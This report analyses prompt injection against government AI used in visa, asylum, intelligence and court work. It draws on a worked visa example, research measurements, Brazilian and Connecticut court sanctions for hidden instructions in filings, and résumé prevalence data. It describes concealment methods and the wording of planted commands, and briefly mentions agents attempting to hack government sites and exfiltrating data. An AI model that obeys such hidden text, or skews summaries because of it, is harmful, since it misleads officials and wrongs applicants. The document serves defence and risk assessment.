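# Prompt injection in government AI: risks at the border, in intelligence, diplomacy and infrastructure, and what assurance could require

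## What is prompt injection, and why does it matter more in government?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from everything in its input. The attacker places text in that input that makes the model follow the attacker instead of the people it works for. The text can be in an email, a web page, a scanned letter or a spreadsheet. It can be written in ordinary sentences, so the attacker doesn't need to break into a computer or write code.

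The weakness became widely known in September 2022, when Riley Goodside showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would abandon a translation if the text told it to do something else. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, though he later credited the term to an online post from that May. The security company Preamble had also found the problem earlier and called it "command injection", as McHugh (2026) recounts in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*. Within days of Goodside's demonstration, users got a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot to reveal its instructions and to threaten to overthrow any president who did not support remote work.

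Governments are bringing LLMs into visa processing, intelligence analysis, diplomatic reporting and the running of power and water systems. In all of these, outsiders write much of the text the models process.

### One stream of text

Officials rarely type directly into a model. Conventional software assembles the model's input, called the prompt, from several parts. The operator's standing instructions come first and cover the tool's purpose, the format to use and what to refuse. The official's request comes next, followed by any documents it concerns. The software joins these parts into one sequence, splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and converts each token into a list of numbers. The model uses that sequence to calculate a probable next token, adds it to the end, and repeats until the answer is complete.

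Developers use special markers to show where the operator's text, the user's text and outside material begin. They also train the model to rank these sources, aiming to have it use documents as information without following instructions in them. But the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence, and the ranking is a learned tendency that nothing enforces. A model can't summarise a document unless the document influences its output, and nothing in the model limits that influence to supplying facts. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice that doesn't create a hard security boundary.

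Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the labels affect a model's internal processing. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained simple classifiers to identify the label from the model's internal activity alone. Then they put text phrased like a user's request inside the label for outside material. In three models, the classifiers identified this text as the user's own words with a probability of between 79% and 88%, whereas they should have identified nearly all of it as outside material if the label alone determined how the model represented the text.

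The same measurement predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent (a model connected to tools, so that it can take actions such as sending email) to reveal secrets. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. That is a correlation, but they also ran something closer to a causal test. When they reworded one family of attacks to remove the imitated style but keep the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. How a passage sounds seems to affect these models more than where it came from. The problem persists in newer models. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (November 2026) still traces successful injections to models' failure to respect the ranking of instructions over data.

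### A visa file, from upload to screen

Take an invented case. A consulate uses an LLM to summarise applications, and one applicant has thin savings and an earlier refusal.

1. The applicant uploads a letter from an employer as a PDF. At the foot of the page, in white type on a white background, stands one sentence addressed to any AI system that summarises the file. It directs the system to leave out the earlier refusal and to describe the applicant's finances as sound.
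2. The consulate's software extracts the text of the letter. Extraction keeps the words and drops the colour, so a sentence that no officer could see now looks like every other sentence in the file.
3. The software builds the prompt: the department's instructions, the officer's request for a summary, the application form, the bank statements, the letter.
4. The model writes the summary token by token, and every token in the prompt bears on the result. If the hidden sentence carries weight as an instruction, the most probable continuation is a summary that omits the refusal.
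5. The officer's screen shows a short, fluent paragraph. An officer who opens the letter to check it finds an ordinary letter with a wide bottom margin.

McHugh calls the letter in such a case the carrier and the white type the concealment. Only the carrier is essential, because a human reader may just as easily miss a sentence in plain black type in a two-hundred-page file.

The attempt might well fail. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page, it succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one model, where it succeeded 26% of the time. A disguised version of the same command succeeded 56–70% of the time. An applicant with access to a commercial copy of the consulate's model could test different versions at home and submit only the one that worked.

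This is *indirect* prompt injection, in which the attacker never touches the system but plants text in something it will read. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) is an early study that uses the term. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is a user typing into the system's own interface, as the people who hijacked the recruitment bot did. A ministry's public chatbot faces direct attempts all day, while systems that process files, reports and feeds mainly face indirect ones. Indirect injection also scales better for the attacker because, as McHugh points out, one planted document reaches every system that reads it.

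### Why databases have a cure and models do not

The most influential official account of the problem comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In December 2025 its technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compared the attack with an older one that security engineers know well. (The NCSC withholds most of its staff's surnames.)

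Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly built website pastes whatever a visitor types into a form straight into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then make the database run it, and so copy or delete records. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before it handles the text, so it cannot run any SQL the text contains.

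Willison, who named prompt injection after SQL injection, hoped in 2022 for a fix like the one for SQL injection, with separate slots for instructions and data. By April 2023 he thought this "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current design of LLMs. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a parser can tell commands from data in SQL because SQL has a formal grammar. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train LLMs to follow instructions wherever they occur. David C writes that inside an LLM "there is only ever 'next token'". Filters that detect attacks, training that favours the operator's instructions and markers around outside text all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that LLMs do not have built in.

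David C hedges his forecast. He writes of "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, went further and proved a version of the claim. Part of their argument asks how well any test could recover the origin of a piece of text, trusted or untrusted, from the model's internal numbers. If the two are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

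½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce the same spread of internal states and 1 when the two spreads never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 even the best possible test gets the origin wrong one time in twenty. Some overlap is certain at the model's entrance, because the word "should" becomes the same list of numbers in a ministry's instructions and in a stranger's letter. At the later stages, where context has altered those numbers, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it. The measurements by Ye and colleagues make that assumption reasonable for the models they examined. The rest of the proof adds that untrusted text feeds into the same calculation that decides whether to refuse or to use a tool, and that no finite course of training can cover the endless ways of encoding the same content.

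The theorem shows that safeguards inside the model cannot be guaranteed to stop every attack. It does not estimate how often attacks succeed, and it does not apply where a separate mechanism decides whether an action may go ahead.

Security writers disagree about whether it helps to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. Narisetty and colleagues group the two with several other classic flaws that all arise when control and data share one channel. They conclude from the history of these flaws that detecting bad input failed and changing the structure worked. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because engineers who have beaten SQL injection will expect a similar patch for prompt injection. The two sides differ mostly in emphasis, since both want the main protection to come from outside the model.

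David C proposes the older idea of a *confused deputy* in place of code injection. A confused deputy is a trusted program with wide powers that someone with fewer powers tricks into using them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* traces the term to the computing company Tymshare, where a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the billing information. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters", with no way to keep their authority apart. His remedy was to make each user supply a permission along with the file, so that the compiler would never apply its own rights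 to a user's request.

An LLM can also follow instructions from two parties once a stranger's document enters its prompt, but there is no point in its computation where a programmer could give authority to one text and deny it to another. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

That claim is about the model, which is only one component of a system. If the consulate's summariser cannot open other applicants' files or change a case's status, no hidden instruction can make it do either. David C recommends building safeguards of this kind in conventional software that follows fixed rules, and adds that an LLM may be the wrong tool where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after the underlying technology had spread through the web but before most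 sites had protected themselves. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the organisations breached in that decade.

### Neighbouring problems

A *jailbreak* is a user's attempt to make a model break its own rules, for example to obtain instructions for a weapon. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. Willison (2024) calls an attack prompt injection only if trusted and untrusted text are combined in one prompt. OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, instead counts jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection. The distinction still matters for defence because no safety rule forbids a favourable summary, so a model that never broke a safety rule could still mislead the visa officer.

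In a prompt injection attack, the attacker only needs to get instructions into the model's input and doesn't have to change the model itself. Poisoning the training data changes the model before deployment, so every copy has the flaw.

Ordinary disinformation is closer to prompt injection, and the same file can contain both. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes between untrusted content that is factually wrong and untrusted content that carries a malicious injection. A forged bank statement makes a false claim about the applicant and can deceive a person as readily as a machine. The hidden sentence in the visa case makes no claim about the applicant, and its only effect on a human reader who found it would be to get the application rejected. Some text is harder to classify because it contains no commands but biases a summary through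 its tone or repetition. A check that looks only for commands will miss it.

Agents can also misbehave without any injected text. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May and June 2026 AI agents tried and failed to hack sites of the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada, apparently while looking for school statistics and century-old divorce records.

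### What government adds

Private firms face prompt injection too, and David C's example is a job applicant who hides text in a CV. The concern is greater in *public-trust functions*, meaning work in which the state exercises power for the public, so that an error can bind people, commit the state or endanger safety. A visa refusal binds a person, a diplomatic note can commit a state, and a wrong valve setting at a waterworks can endanger a town. The term is unrelated to the "public trust" category in US federal employment, which concerns background checks for certain posts.

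Adversaries may write the text that a government AI system processes. Intelligence analysts read material produced by targets and hostile services, some of which have the money and staff to test an injection against many models before using it. Governments also often cannot refuse to read a document. A company can discard a suspicious CV, but a visa office generally has to consider the applications it receives. Border and intelligence agencies have long experience with forged papers and planted stories, which most recruiters lack. But that experience is with documents meant to deceive people, and it does not help staff notice text that is hidden from them but processed by the software.

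A government AI system's output carries the authority of the state. A customer misinformed by a shop's chatbot can go to another shop, but an immigration applicant has no alternative service. Official summaries also go into files that other officials later rely on, so one corrupted paragraph can affect later decisions as well as the one it was written for.

Many offices may share one model. The Government of Canada (2025) describes a question-answering service in which a single model, with separate instructions for each department, serves ten institutions, including the tax and immigration authorities. That service draws only on the government's own web pages, so outsiders have little chance to write its input. A translation tool lacks this protection because it has to process whatever text people give it. The Logic's *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* reports a federal plan for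 one such tool for all public servants. When offices share a model, an attack phrasing that works on one has a good chance of working on the others. But sharing also lets a central team watch for attacks and correct a fault everywhere at once.

Injected text can then do three kinds of harm, and each needs something different from the system around the model.

In a *changed judgement*, the attacker skews the model's summary, score or translation, and an official acts on it. This can happen even when the model has no tools and no access to secrets. It is probably the hardest of the three to notice afterwards, because the request and the answer both look normal in the system's logs.

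*Leaking data*, or exfiltration, requires a model with access to confidential information and a way to send it out. McHugh describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as a demonstration of this. Text in an external email could make the assistant send out material from its current working context, using access it already had.

An *unauthorised action* is possible only if the AI system is an agent, meaning that it can use tools to act. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which an email invitation led an assistant to switch on a boiler. The consulate would face a similar risk if its system could set an application's status to approved, or write to the applicant in the consulate's name. David C's rule for estimating the damage is to ask what the attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

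## Who has tried to inject instructions into official decisions?

The best-documented attempts come from litigants and their lawyers. Courts are more likely than most public offices to expose hidden instructions, because each side has a reason to inspect the other's papers and a judge who punishes someone for hidden text usually has to explain why in public. A visa office that found the same text could refuse the application without disclosing what it had found.

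In 2025 the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel asked in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* whether litigants would start hiding instructions in their filings to skew the summaries that courts' AI tools produce. He had read about white text in academic work that seemed to manipulate automated reviews. He called his question a thought exercise and hoped it would prove unnecessary. Within about a year, courts in two countries had punished people for hiding such instructions in filings.

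### Brazil

On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in the northern Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers over a sentence in white type addressed to AI. Their client was suing an employer over severance pay, overtime and a hazard allowance. The fine came to R$84,200, or about US$16,000. It was a tenth of the value of the claim, and the court also referred the lawyers for discipline, according to *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026). An article from OAB-MT, the Mato Grosso branch of Brazil's bar association, calls the ruling the country's first public precedent for punishing lawyers over prompt injection.

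Tavares (2026), in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais*, a report for BBC News Brasil, quotes the sentence that the Brazilian lawyers put in their petition. It told any AI to contest the petition only superficially and to leave its documents unchallenged. Contesting a petition is the defendant's job, so the lawyers were probably aiming at a tool that the employer's side might use. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* instead describes an attack on the court's own AI, which flagged the text. The lawyers publicly rejected the fine and said they had wanted to protect their client from AI. The text probably made no difference, because the employer defaulted and the court granted part of the claim on that basis.

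In 2025, a lawyer filed a petition in São Paulo against a bank. It contained white text, plainly aimed at the court, that instructed any AI agent to grant free legal aid and urgent relief and to summon the defendant. The court found the text only in May 2026, while using its own AI tools under supervision, and the judge ordered the lawyer to explain. His firm told Tavares that many people worked on its filings and that it was investigating.

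In Ibirité, Minas Gerais, a bank's lawyers found and reported a hidden command across the 20 pages of the claimant's appeal, instructing any chatbot asked for a summary to favour the claimant. On 29 May the judge fined the claimant's lawyer R$8,100. A judge in the state of Paraíba fined another lawyer R$32,800 in June, PB Agora reported in *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). The labour appeal court for Bahia, the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, found white text at the end of a worker's appeal that directed the reader to grant everything the appeal asked for. The court imposed a fine and ordered disciplinary and criminal inquiries.

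By then the senior courts were searching for hidden text themselves. The Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for most non-constitutional matters, opened an internal inquiry on 20 May. In August its technology staff reported that they were using machines bought for AI work to analyse prompt injection, according to the minutes of its technology committee (*Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia*, 2026). Bonin's *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (2026) reports that the court had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings by 11 November. Meanwhile, the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts' administration, had proposed measures for all courts to prevent, detect and audit such attacks (*Nota Técnica N. 2635739*, 2026).

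The Supreme Federal Court, which hears constitutional cases, had its first prompt injection case in September. A tool that its technology staff had built to look for malicious interference caught the attempt (Agência Brasil, *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF*, 2026). The lawyer admitted the tactic and blamed "anguish", while Justice Cristiano Zanin denied using AI for his votes (Macia, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*, 2026). News reports on 1 October said that Justice Alexandre de Moraes had fined a lawyer R$5,000. That lawyer was defending a man accused over the January 2023 attack on Brazil's seats of government (Pontes, *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, 2026). These reports may concern the same lawyer.

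### Connecticut

The first known American sanction followed in August 2026, in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. Matthew Elliott, representing himself in the Connecticut Superior Court, had asked for a default judgment, which the chief clerk refused. On 24 July he filed a new motion with instructions in three-point white type under the heading and again at the end. They told any AI model reading the motion to agree with it and work towards reversing the clerk's refusal.

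A person, not software, caught the hidden prompt by looking closer at the motion, which had more white space than Elliott's other filings. Bush and Gray credit the judge, Walter Spader, who was reviewing the docket on paper. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* credits "someone working for the court".

Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. Elliott's next filings contained more concealed text, made up of some nonsense, a greeting saying he hoped the reader could not see it, and a link to a comic video. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* quotes the judge's findings on each. At the hearing, Elliott said the original instructions were an audit to find out whether anyone was reading his papers, because some of the court's orders consisted only of the word "DENIED". He said the later messages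 were jokes.

Spader did not believe him. In his decision of 6 August, he compared hidden instructions to a private conversation with the judge, which the other side cannot hear or answer. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the ruling at length, including Spader's observation that Connecticut's new AI rules would not have caught the attempt. Those rules require people to check an AI tool's output, but Elliott had tampered with the input. Spader therefore relied on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. He let the lawsuit continue but withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott must file all future documents on paper.

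White text disappears when a page is printed, so the remedy works against the method Elliott used. But Elliott told 404 Media that very pale grey text could survive printing and reappear in the clerk's scan.

Spader wrote that the instructions had no effect on any ruling because the court does not use AI to review filings. He did use Google's Gemini to translate the Parauapebas decision, which he cited in support of his own.

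### The best base rate comes from job applications

Court cases show that people try this, but not how often. The best evidence of frequency comes from recruitment. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés for text that was invisible to people but readable by machines. The résumés came from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that has since built the study's detectors into its products.

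The main detector first uses simple rules to flag type smaller than four points, lettering almost the same colour as its background, and words that leave hardly any ink on the page. An LLM then reads only those fragments and judges whether someone hid them on purpose or they are harmless leftovers, such as pieces of a watermark. Screening the whole collection this way costs about $20. A second, slower detector gives an image-capable model both the page as it looks and the text that software extracts from it, and prompts the model to identify the differences.

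Zhang and colleagues ran both detectors on 62,029 of the résumés and checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Hidden manipulation confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Main detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From this they estimate that 86% of the main detector's alarms are correct. Across the full collection it flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.03%.

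Zhang and colleagues call that figure a conservative lower bound, but the checks don't support that. About one alarm in seven is false, and removing those brings the rate down to roughly 0.9%. The number of missed cases is much less certain. A check of 100 unflagged résumés found nothing, but that result is statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%, or some 1,800 of the 61,151 résumés. That is twice as many as the two detectors flagged together. The true rate could therefore be a little under 1% or several times higher.

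The trend is also less alarming than the noticeable increase that the paper's abstract reports for the past one to two years. In the data that go back furthest, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In a separate set of recent résumés, it fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. Because hireEZ handled more résumés each month, the number with hidden text kept growing even as the share fell. Zhang and colleagues suspect the share fell because applicants have become wary of getting caught.

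The rate has been steady since 2019, when few recruiters used LLMs, because over 90% of the hidden text contains no instruction. This text consists of extra skills, qualifications or phrases copied from the job advertisement, an old trick for getting past keyword filters. Zhang and colleagues count it as prompt injection because it can sway an LLM too. Explicit instructions to the model, like those in the court cases, appeared in 9.5% of the flagged résumés in the recent set and 4.3% in the older one. In total, about 140 résumés contained them, or one in 1,400.

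All the instructions were in ordinary readable language. None showed signs of the automated optimisation that researchers use to strengthen attacks, which often produces text that looks like gibberish. The team does not know whether any of the instructions got an applicant an interview, because the data did not include hiring outcomes and the team chose not to test live systems.

The study's results also give any office that plans to buy a detector reason for caution. Three general-purpose products were tested on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two of them found only five and seven of the 100. The third found 87, but more than 99% of its alarms were false.

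### From job applicants to applicants to the state

Someone applying for a job is in much the same position as someone applying for a visa or a benefit. Both write most of their own file and want a particular answer. Both may suspect that software will read the file before a person does, though they can't see how the software works. Adding a hidden line to the file takes almost no effort.

But a visa applicant risks more than a job seeker, who can send one résumé to a hundred employers and loses little if a few discard it. The visa applicant has to give a real identity, and a finding of deception can count against later applications. That should make attempts rarer, though perhaps also more careful. Hidden keywords are less useful to a visa applicant because no one is matching the file against a job advertisement, so explicit instructions might make up a larger share of attempts. Many people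 also apply to the state through paid agents, and an agent who adds hidden text to a template could put it into hundreds of files at once.

The Brazilian lawyers may be a better guide to how people behave when they have something to lose. They were dealing with the state under their own names and professional licences, and some still injected instructions. The 40 filings at the STJ would give a more relevant base rate than the résumés if we knew how many filings were searched.

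### Why the record is thin

In March 2026 the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that supports the cyber defences of American state and local bodies, judged in *Prompt Injections* that the attacks are "likely an increasing threat" to those bodies. It reasoned that they have adopted generative AI widely, that the technology is susceptible, and that attackers intend to target it. It also cited public reporting that attackers are already testing injections to steal information and gain access to networks. This evidence gives good grounds for expecting attacks, but it doesn't include a successful attack on a public body.

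The court cases do not show that hidden text changed a decision either. In Connecticut the judge ruled out any effect, and in Parauapebas the employer's default explains the result. None of the other Brazilian reports establishes an effect.

The threat may be overstated. The known attempts are crude, and some targeted AI systems that the court did not use. Current models often resist commands this blunt. When 404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, ChatGPT ruled against him. When asked about hidden text, it replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. That was a single trial, and Techdirt recalls similar tests by lawyers in which some models missed the hidden text. Brazil also requires human review of AI output and forbids fully automated decisions, so a skewed summary would still have to get past a reviewer.

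The other explanation is that successful attacks go unseen. In every recorded case, somebody found the text because it was badly hidden. White type is easy to detect by comparing the visible page with the extracted text. An instruction in ordinary black type would pass that check, and the skewed summary would look normal in the logs.

How these cases came to light partly supports this second view. The São Paulo petition went unnoticed in the court's files for months. The STJ found its 40 filings after it began to search, which suggests that Brazil's long list of cases reflects how hard its courts looked as well as how its lawyers behave. In Ibirité, the bank's lawyers found the command because they had good reason to study their opponent's appeal. Visa applications have no opposing party to scrutinize them, and neither does most of what intelligence analysts and embassies read.

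Bush and Gray describe another office where attempts could go unnoticed. The US Patent and Trademark Office charges extra for applications that are not in a machine-readable format, and its examiners use an AI tool to search the text of applications. Competitors are also allowed to submit documents to an applicant's file, and they could hide text in those documents. Bush and Gray cite no case of anyone trying this.

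All this is strong evidence that attempts are undercounted, but much weaker evidence that some succeeded undetected, because searches mostly find blunt attempts, which models resist best. A court could learn more with little effort by running each filing that contains hidden text through its own AI tool twice, with and without that text, and comparing the summaries. The STJ has at least 40 such filings to start with. To find out whether a changed summary changed a ruling, the court would also need a record of what the judge's staff had on screen when they prepared the decision.

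## How could injected text change a decision at the border?

No case of prompt injection in a visa or asylum file appears to be public, so any estimate of the risk has to start by identifying which systems process text that outsiders can write. It also has to establish which of those systems are LLMs, because a hidden instruction only works on a model that has learned to follow instructions.

### Which systems process outsiders' text

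The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes an inventory of its AI systems, which listed more than 200 uses in January 2026 (FedScoop, *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, 2026). DHS revised the inventory in July (FedScoop, *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, 2026). Alma's *What Employers Should Know About USCIS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* and the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Immigration Adjudications* (2026), both guides for employers, add detail. The main source for Britain is the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

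In the table, ICE is Immigration and Customs Enforcement, USCIS is the agency that decides asylum and residence applications, and CBP is Customs and Border Protection.

| System | Text it processes | Who can write that text | LLM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE tip processing | Incoming tips | Anyone | Yes |
| ICE ELITE | Criminal records, warrants | Police and courts | Generative AI |
| ICE live translation | Statements in immigration interviews | The person interviewed | Not stated |
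| USCIS translation | Foreign-language documents | Applicants and third parties | Not stated |
| USCIS similarity model | Applicants' narratives | Applicants and their advisers | Not described as one |
| USCIS evidence classifier | Uploaded evidence | Applicants and third parties | Not described as one |
| CBP Babel X | Social media, open sources | Anyone | Not stated |
| UK Asylum Case Summarisation | Interview transcripts | Officials, recording what claimants say | Yes |
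| UK Asylum Policy Search | Country policy notes | Officials | Yes |

ICE's tip processing looks like the easiest target, because strangers write the tips and an LLM sorts them. The translation tools are harder to judge. An older model trained only to translate would probably translate a hidden instruction, whereas an LLM might follow it. Applicants can evade the similarity model by rewording a copied story, but the model has no instructions for them to override.

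Injected text can't affect face matching. The Mobile Fortify app, which ICE and CBP use, compares faces and fingerprints with agency records. An altered image might fool the app, but that is a different attack. ICE's "Hurricane Score", introduced in 2019 and now retired, used case information to rate how likely a person was to abscond, on a scale of one to five. Instructions written for an AI could not have changed the score, although false case information could have distorted it.

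ICE is also building a platform called STELLA that lets its developers connect LLMs to stored documents. In July DHS listed it as not yet deployed, and in September ICE said it was still choosing the models, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development*. If ICE connects such a tool to case files, any instruction already in those files will become part of its input, even one that had sat there harmlessly for years before the agency used an LLM to read them.

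The two British tools are LLMs, but attackers would have trouble getting injected text into them. Both run on GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants them suspended. Asylum claimants can't hide text in a spoken interview, and a command addressed to an AI would sound odd to the interviewer. They could still influence the summary through tone and repetition. Claimants may also correct the interview record, and those corrections could carry injected text if the tool processes them. To reach the policy search tool, an attacker would need officials to copy the planted text into a country note.

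### From the text to the officer

In a British asylum interview, the claimant's statements, often made through an interpreter, go into a Home Office transcript that can run to 50 pages or more. The summarisation tool condenses the transcript, and the caseworker uses the summary to understand the case before deciding it.

In the pilots between May and December 2024, the summaries saved 23 minutes per case, or 32% of the time spent reviewing transcripts. The policy search tool saved 37 minutes. Specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 26 caseworkers who responded to a survey, 23%, or only about six people, were not fully confident in the remaining summaries.

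The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions. But the specialists had already removed the bad summaries, so the pilot did not test what happens when a caseworker relies on one.

The tool went live in April 2026 without that check on every summary. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports from Home Office disclosures that specialists have since examined 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. That failure rate of 22% doesn't prove that the tool got worse after the pilot, which may have applied a different standard. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so Open Rights Group's figure that specialists checked 0.3% of them appears to rest on an estimated total.

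None of these failures needed an attacker, but they would make an attack harder to notice, because a caseworker who finds a bad summary has good reason to blame the tool. The marking form scores whether a summary left out the most important facts, but a low score on that point cannot fail the summary. An attacker who wanted to hide an earlier refusal would be trying to cause this kind of omission.

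The minister Alex Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must still read all the evidence (*Asylum*, 2026). But they do not have to check the AI's output against the source, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026). The pilot's summaries gave no references to the transcript, so caseworkers had to search it to check a claim. Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes were spent reading the transcript, and argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record.

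In the United States, USCIS software splits an upload into separate documents, tags them to help the officer find each item, and can translate them. A wrong tag could keep an officer from finding a document, but a hidden instruction probably does nothing until an LLM summarises the file.

Strangers can add text to an applicant's record through social media. The law firm Fredrikson reports that USCIS plans to ask for information about applicants' accounts over the previous five years, and Cozen O'Connor says that consulates use AI tools to flag posts for further review. Other people can reply to an applicant's posts or tag the applicant in their own. If a screening tool collects those replies and passes them to an LLM, a stranger's text could help produce a risk flag. The officer would then see a warning attached to the applicant's name, perhaps without the reply that caused it.

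### Who would plant the text?

What follows is argument about motives and opportunities, since there are no recorded cases to draw on.

An applicant trying to help their own case probably gets one attempt and little feedback. If refused, they may not learn whether the hidden text failed or an officer noticed it. Most such attempts would probably be as crude as those in the court cases.

A smuggling network could sell bank statements and employers' letters that already contain the injected text, perhaps without telling the buyers. It would learn which customers got in and could improve the wording. Reusing the same text would make it easier to detect. USCIS already searches for similar language across filings, and Mayer Brown's *How AI Is Reshaping US Immigration Strategy and Compliance* (2025) suggests that a new DHS vetting centre may do the same. The network could use an LLM to reword each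 copy, though some versions might then stop working.

A state that wants its agent admitted can spend far more on testing. It also has other methods, such as genuine passports and well-prepared cover stories, so injection would mainly help it counter damaging information that it cannot remove from the file.

An enemy, such as a violent former partner, a business rival or a government pursuing a dissident, might instead want an innocent person refused. The enemy risks little, because they can send a tip or reply to a post without putting their own immigration case at stake. A false tip can cause harm without injection, but an injected instruction might also get it marked as urgent or credible.

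A recent change in American asylum procedure makes this last attack more dangerous. DHS's *Affirmative Asylum Referrals Without Interview* (2026), in force since 28 July, lets officers send certain applications to an immigration court based on the written record alone. The letter giving the reasons no longer has to assess the applicant's credibility. DHS estimates that the change could affect about 132,167 new applicants a year and up to 444,724 of the 1.43 million pending cases.

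USCIS must still interview applicants before granting asylum, so the interview remains a check on planted text that helps an applicant. But an applicant harmed by planted text may be referred to court without an interview and never get the chance to respond to the text. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS allows asylum officers to bypass some interviews* (2026) notes that the court may then reject the case "without a hearing". DHS expects few applicants with good claims to lose out, because an officer still reviews the record. In a lawsuit against the rule, Immigration Equality (2026) argues that an applicant's testimony is the most critical evidence in an asylum case. The rule's summary does not mention an LLM selecting cases for referral, so the danger depends on planted text reaching the record some other way.

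### A worked example

Suppose an immigration service uses an LLM to summarise 1,000,000 files a year. All the numbers here are invented, though the 1% is close to the share of résumés found to contain hidden text.

- 1% of the files contain hidden instructions, which makes 10,000 attempts.
- 5% of the attempts skew the summary enough to change the outcome unless an officer notices, which makes 500.
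- Officers catch 80% of those, which leaves 100 altered outcomes.

As a formula:

altered outcomes = files × attempt rate × success rate × (1 − catch rate)

| What changes | Altered outcomes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| Attempts double to 2% | 200 |
| Officers catch 40% | 300 |
| Officers catch none | 500 |
| Half of attempts succeed against the model | 1,000 |
| Officers catch 95% | 25 |

Doubling the attempt rate or the success rate doubles the harm, so the importance of each factor depends on how far it could move. Weaker checking by officers could multiply the harm by five at most. The success rate could rise twentyfold, and attackers can raise it themselves by testing. The attempt rate could in theory rise even more, but only if far more applicants risked getting caught. The success rate therefore has the most effect on the worst case. A service that cannot fix the model may find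 it easier to improve the catch rate, and raising that from 80% to 90% would halve the harm. This assumes that officers compare the summary with the file, which is far from certain.

The averages also obscure differences in attackers' skill. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 attempts are expert ones that beat the model 70% of the time and get past officers in 80% of those cases. They would produce 56 altered outcomes and the other 9,900 attempts would produce 99, so 1% of the attempts would account for more than a third of the altered outcomes.

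In the original example, any one attempt has a 1% chance of getting through both the model and the officer. That might deter an ordinary applicant. A state that needs only one agent admitted can send several, and the chance that at least one of *n* gets through is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

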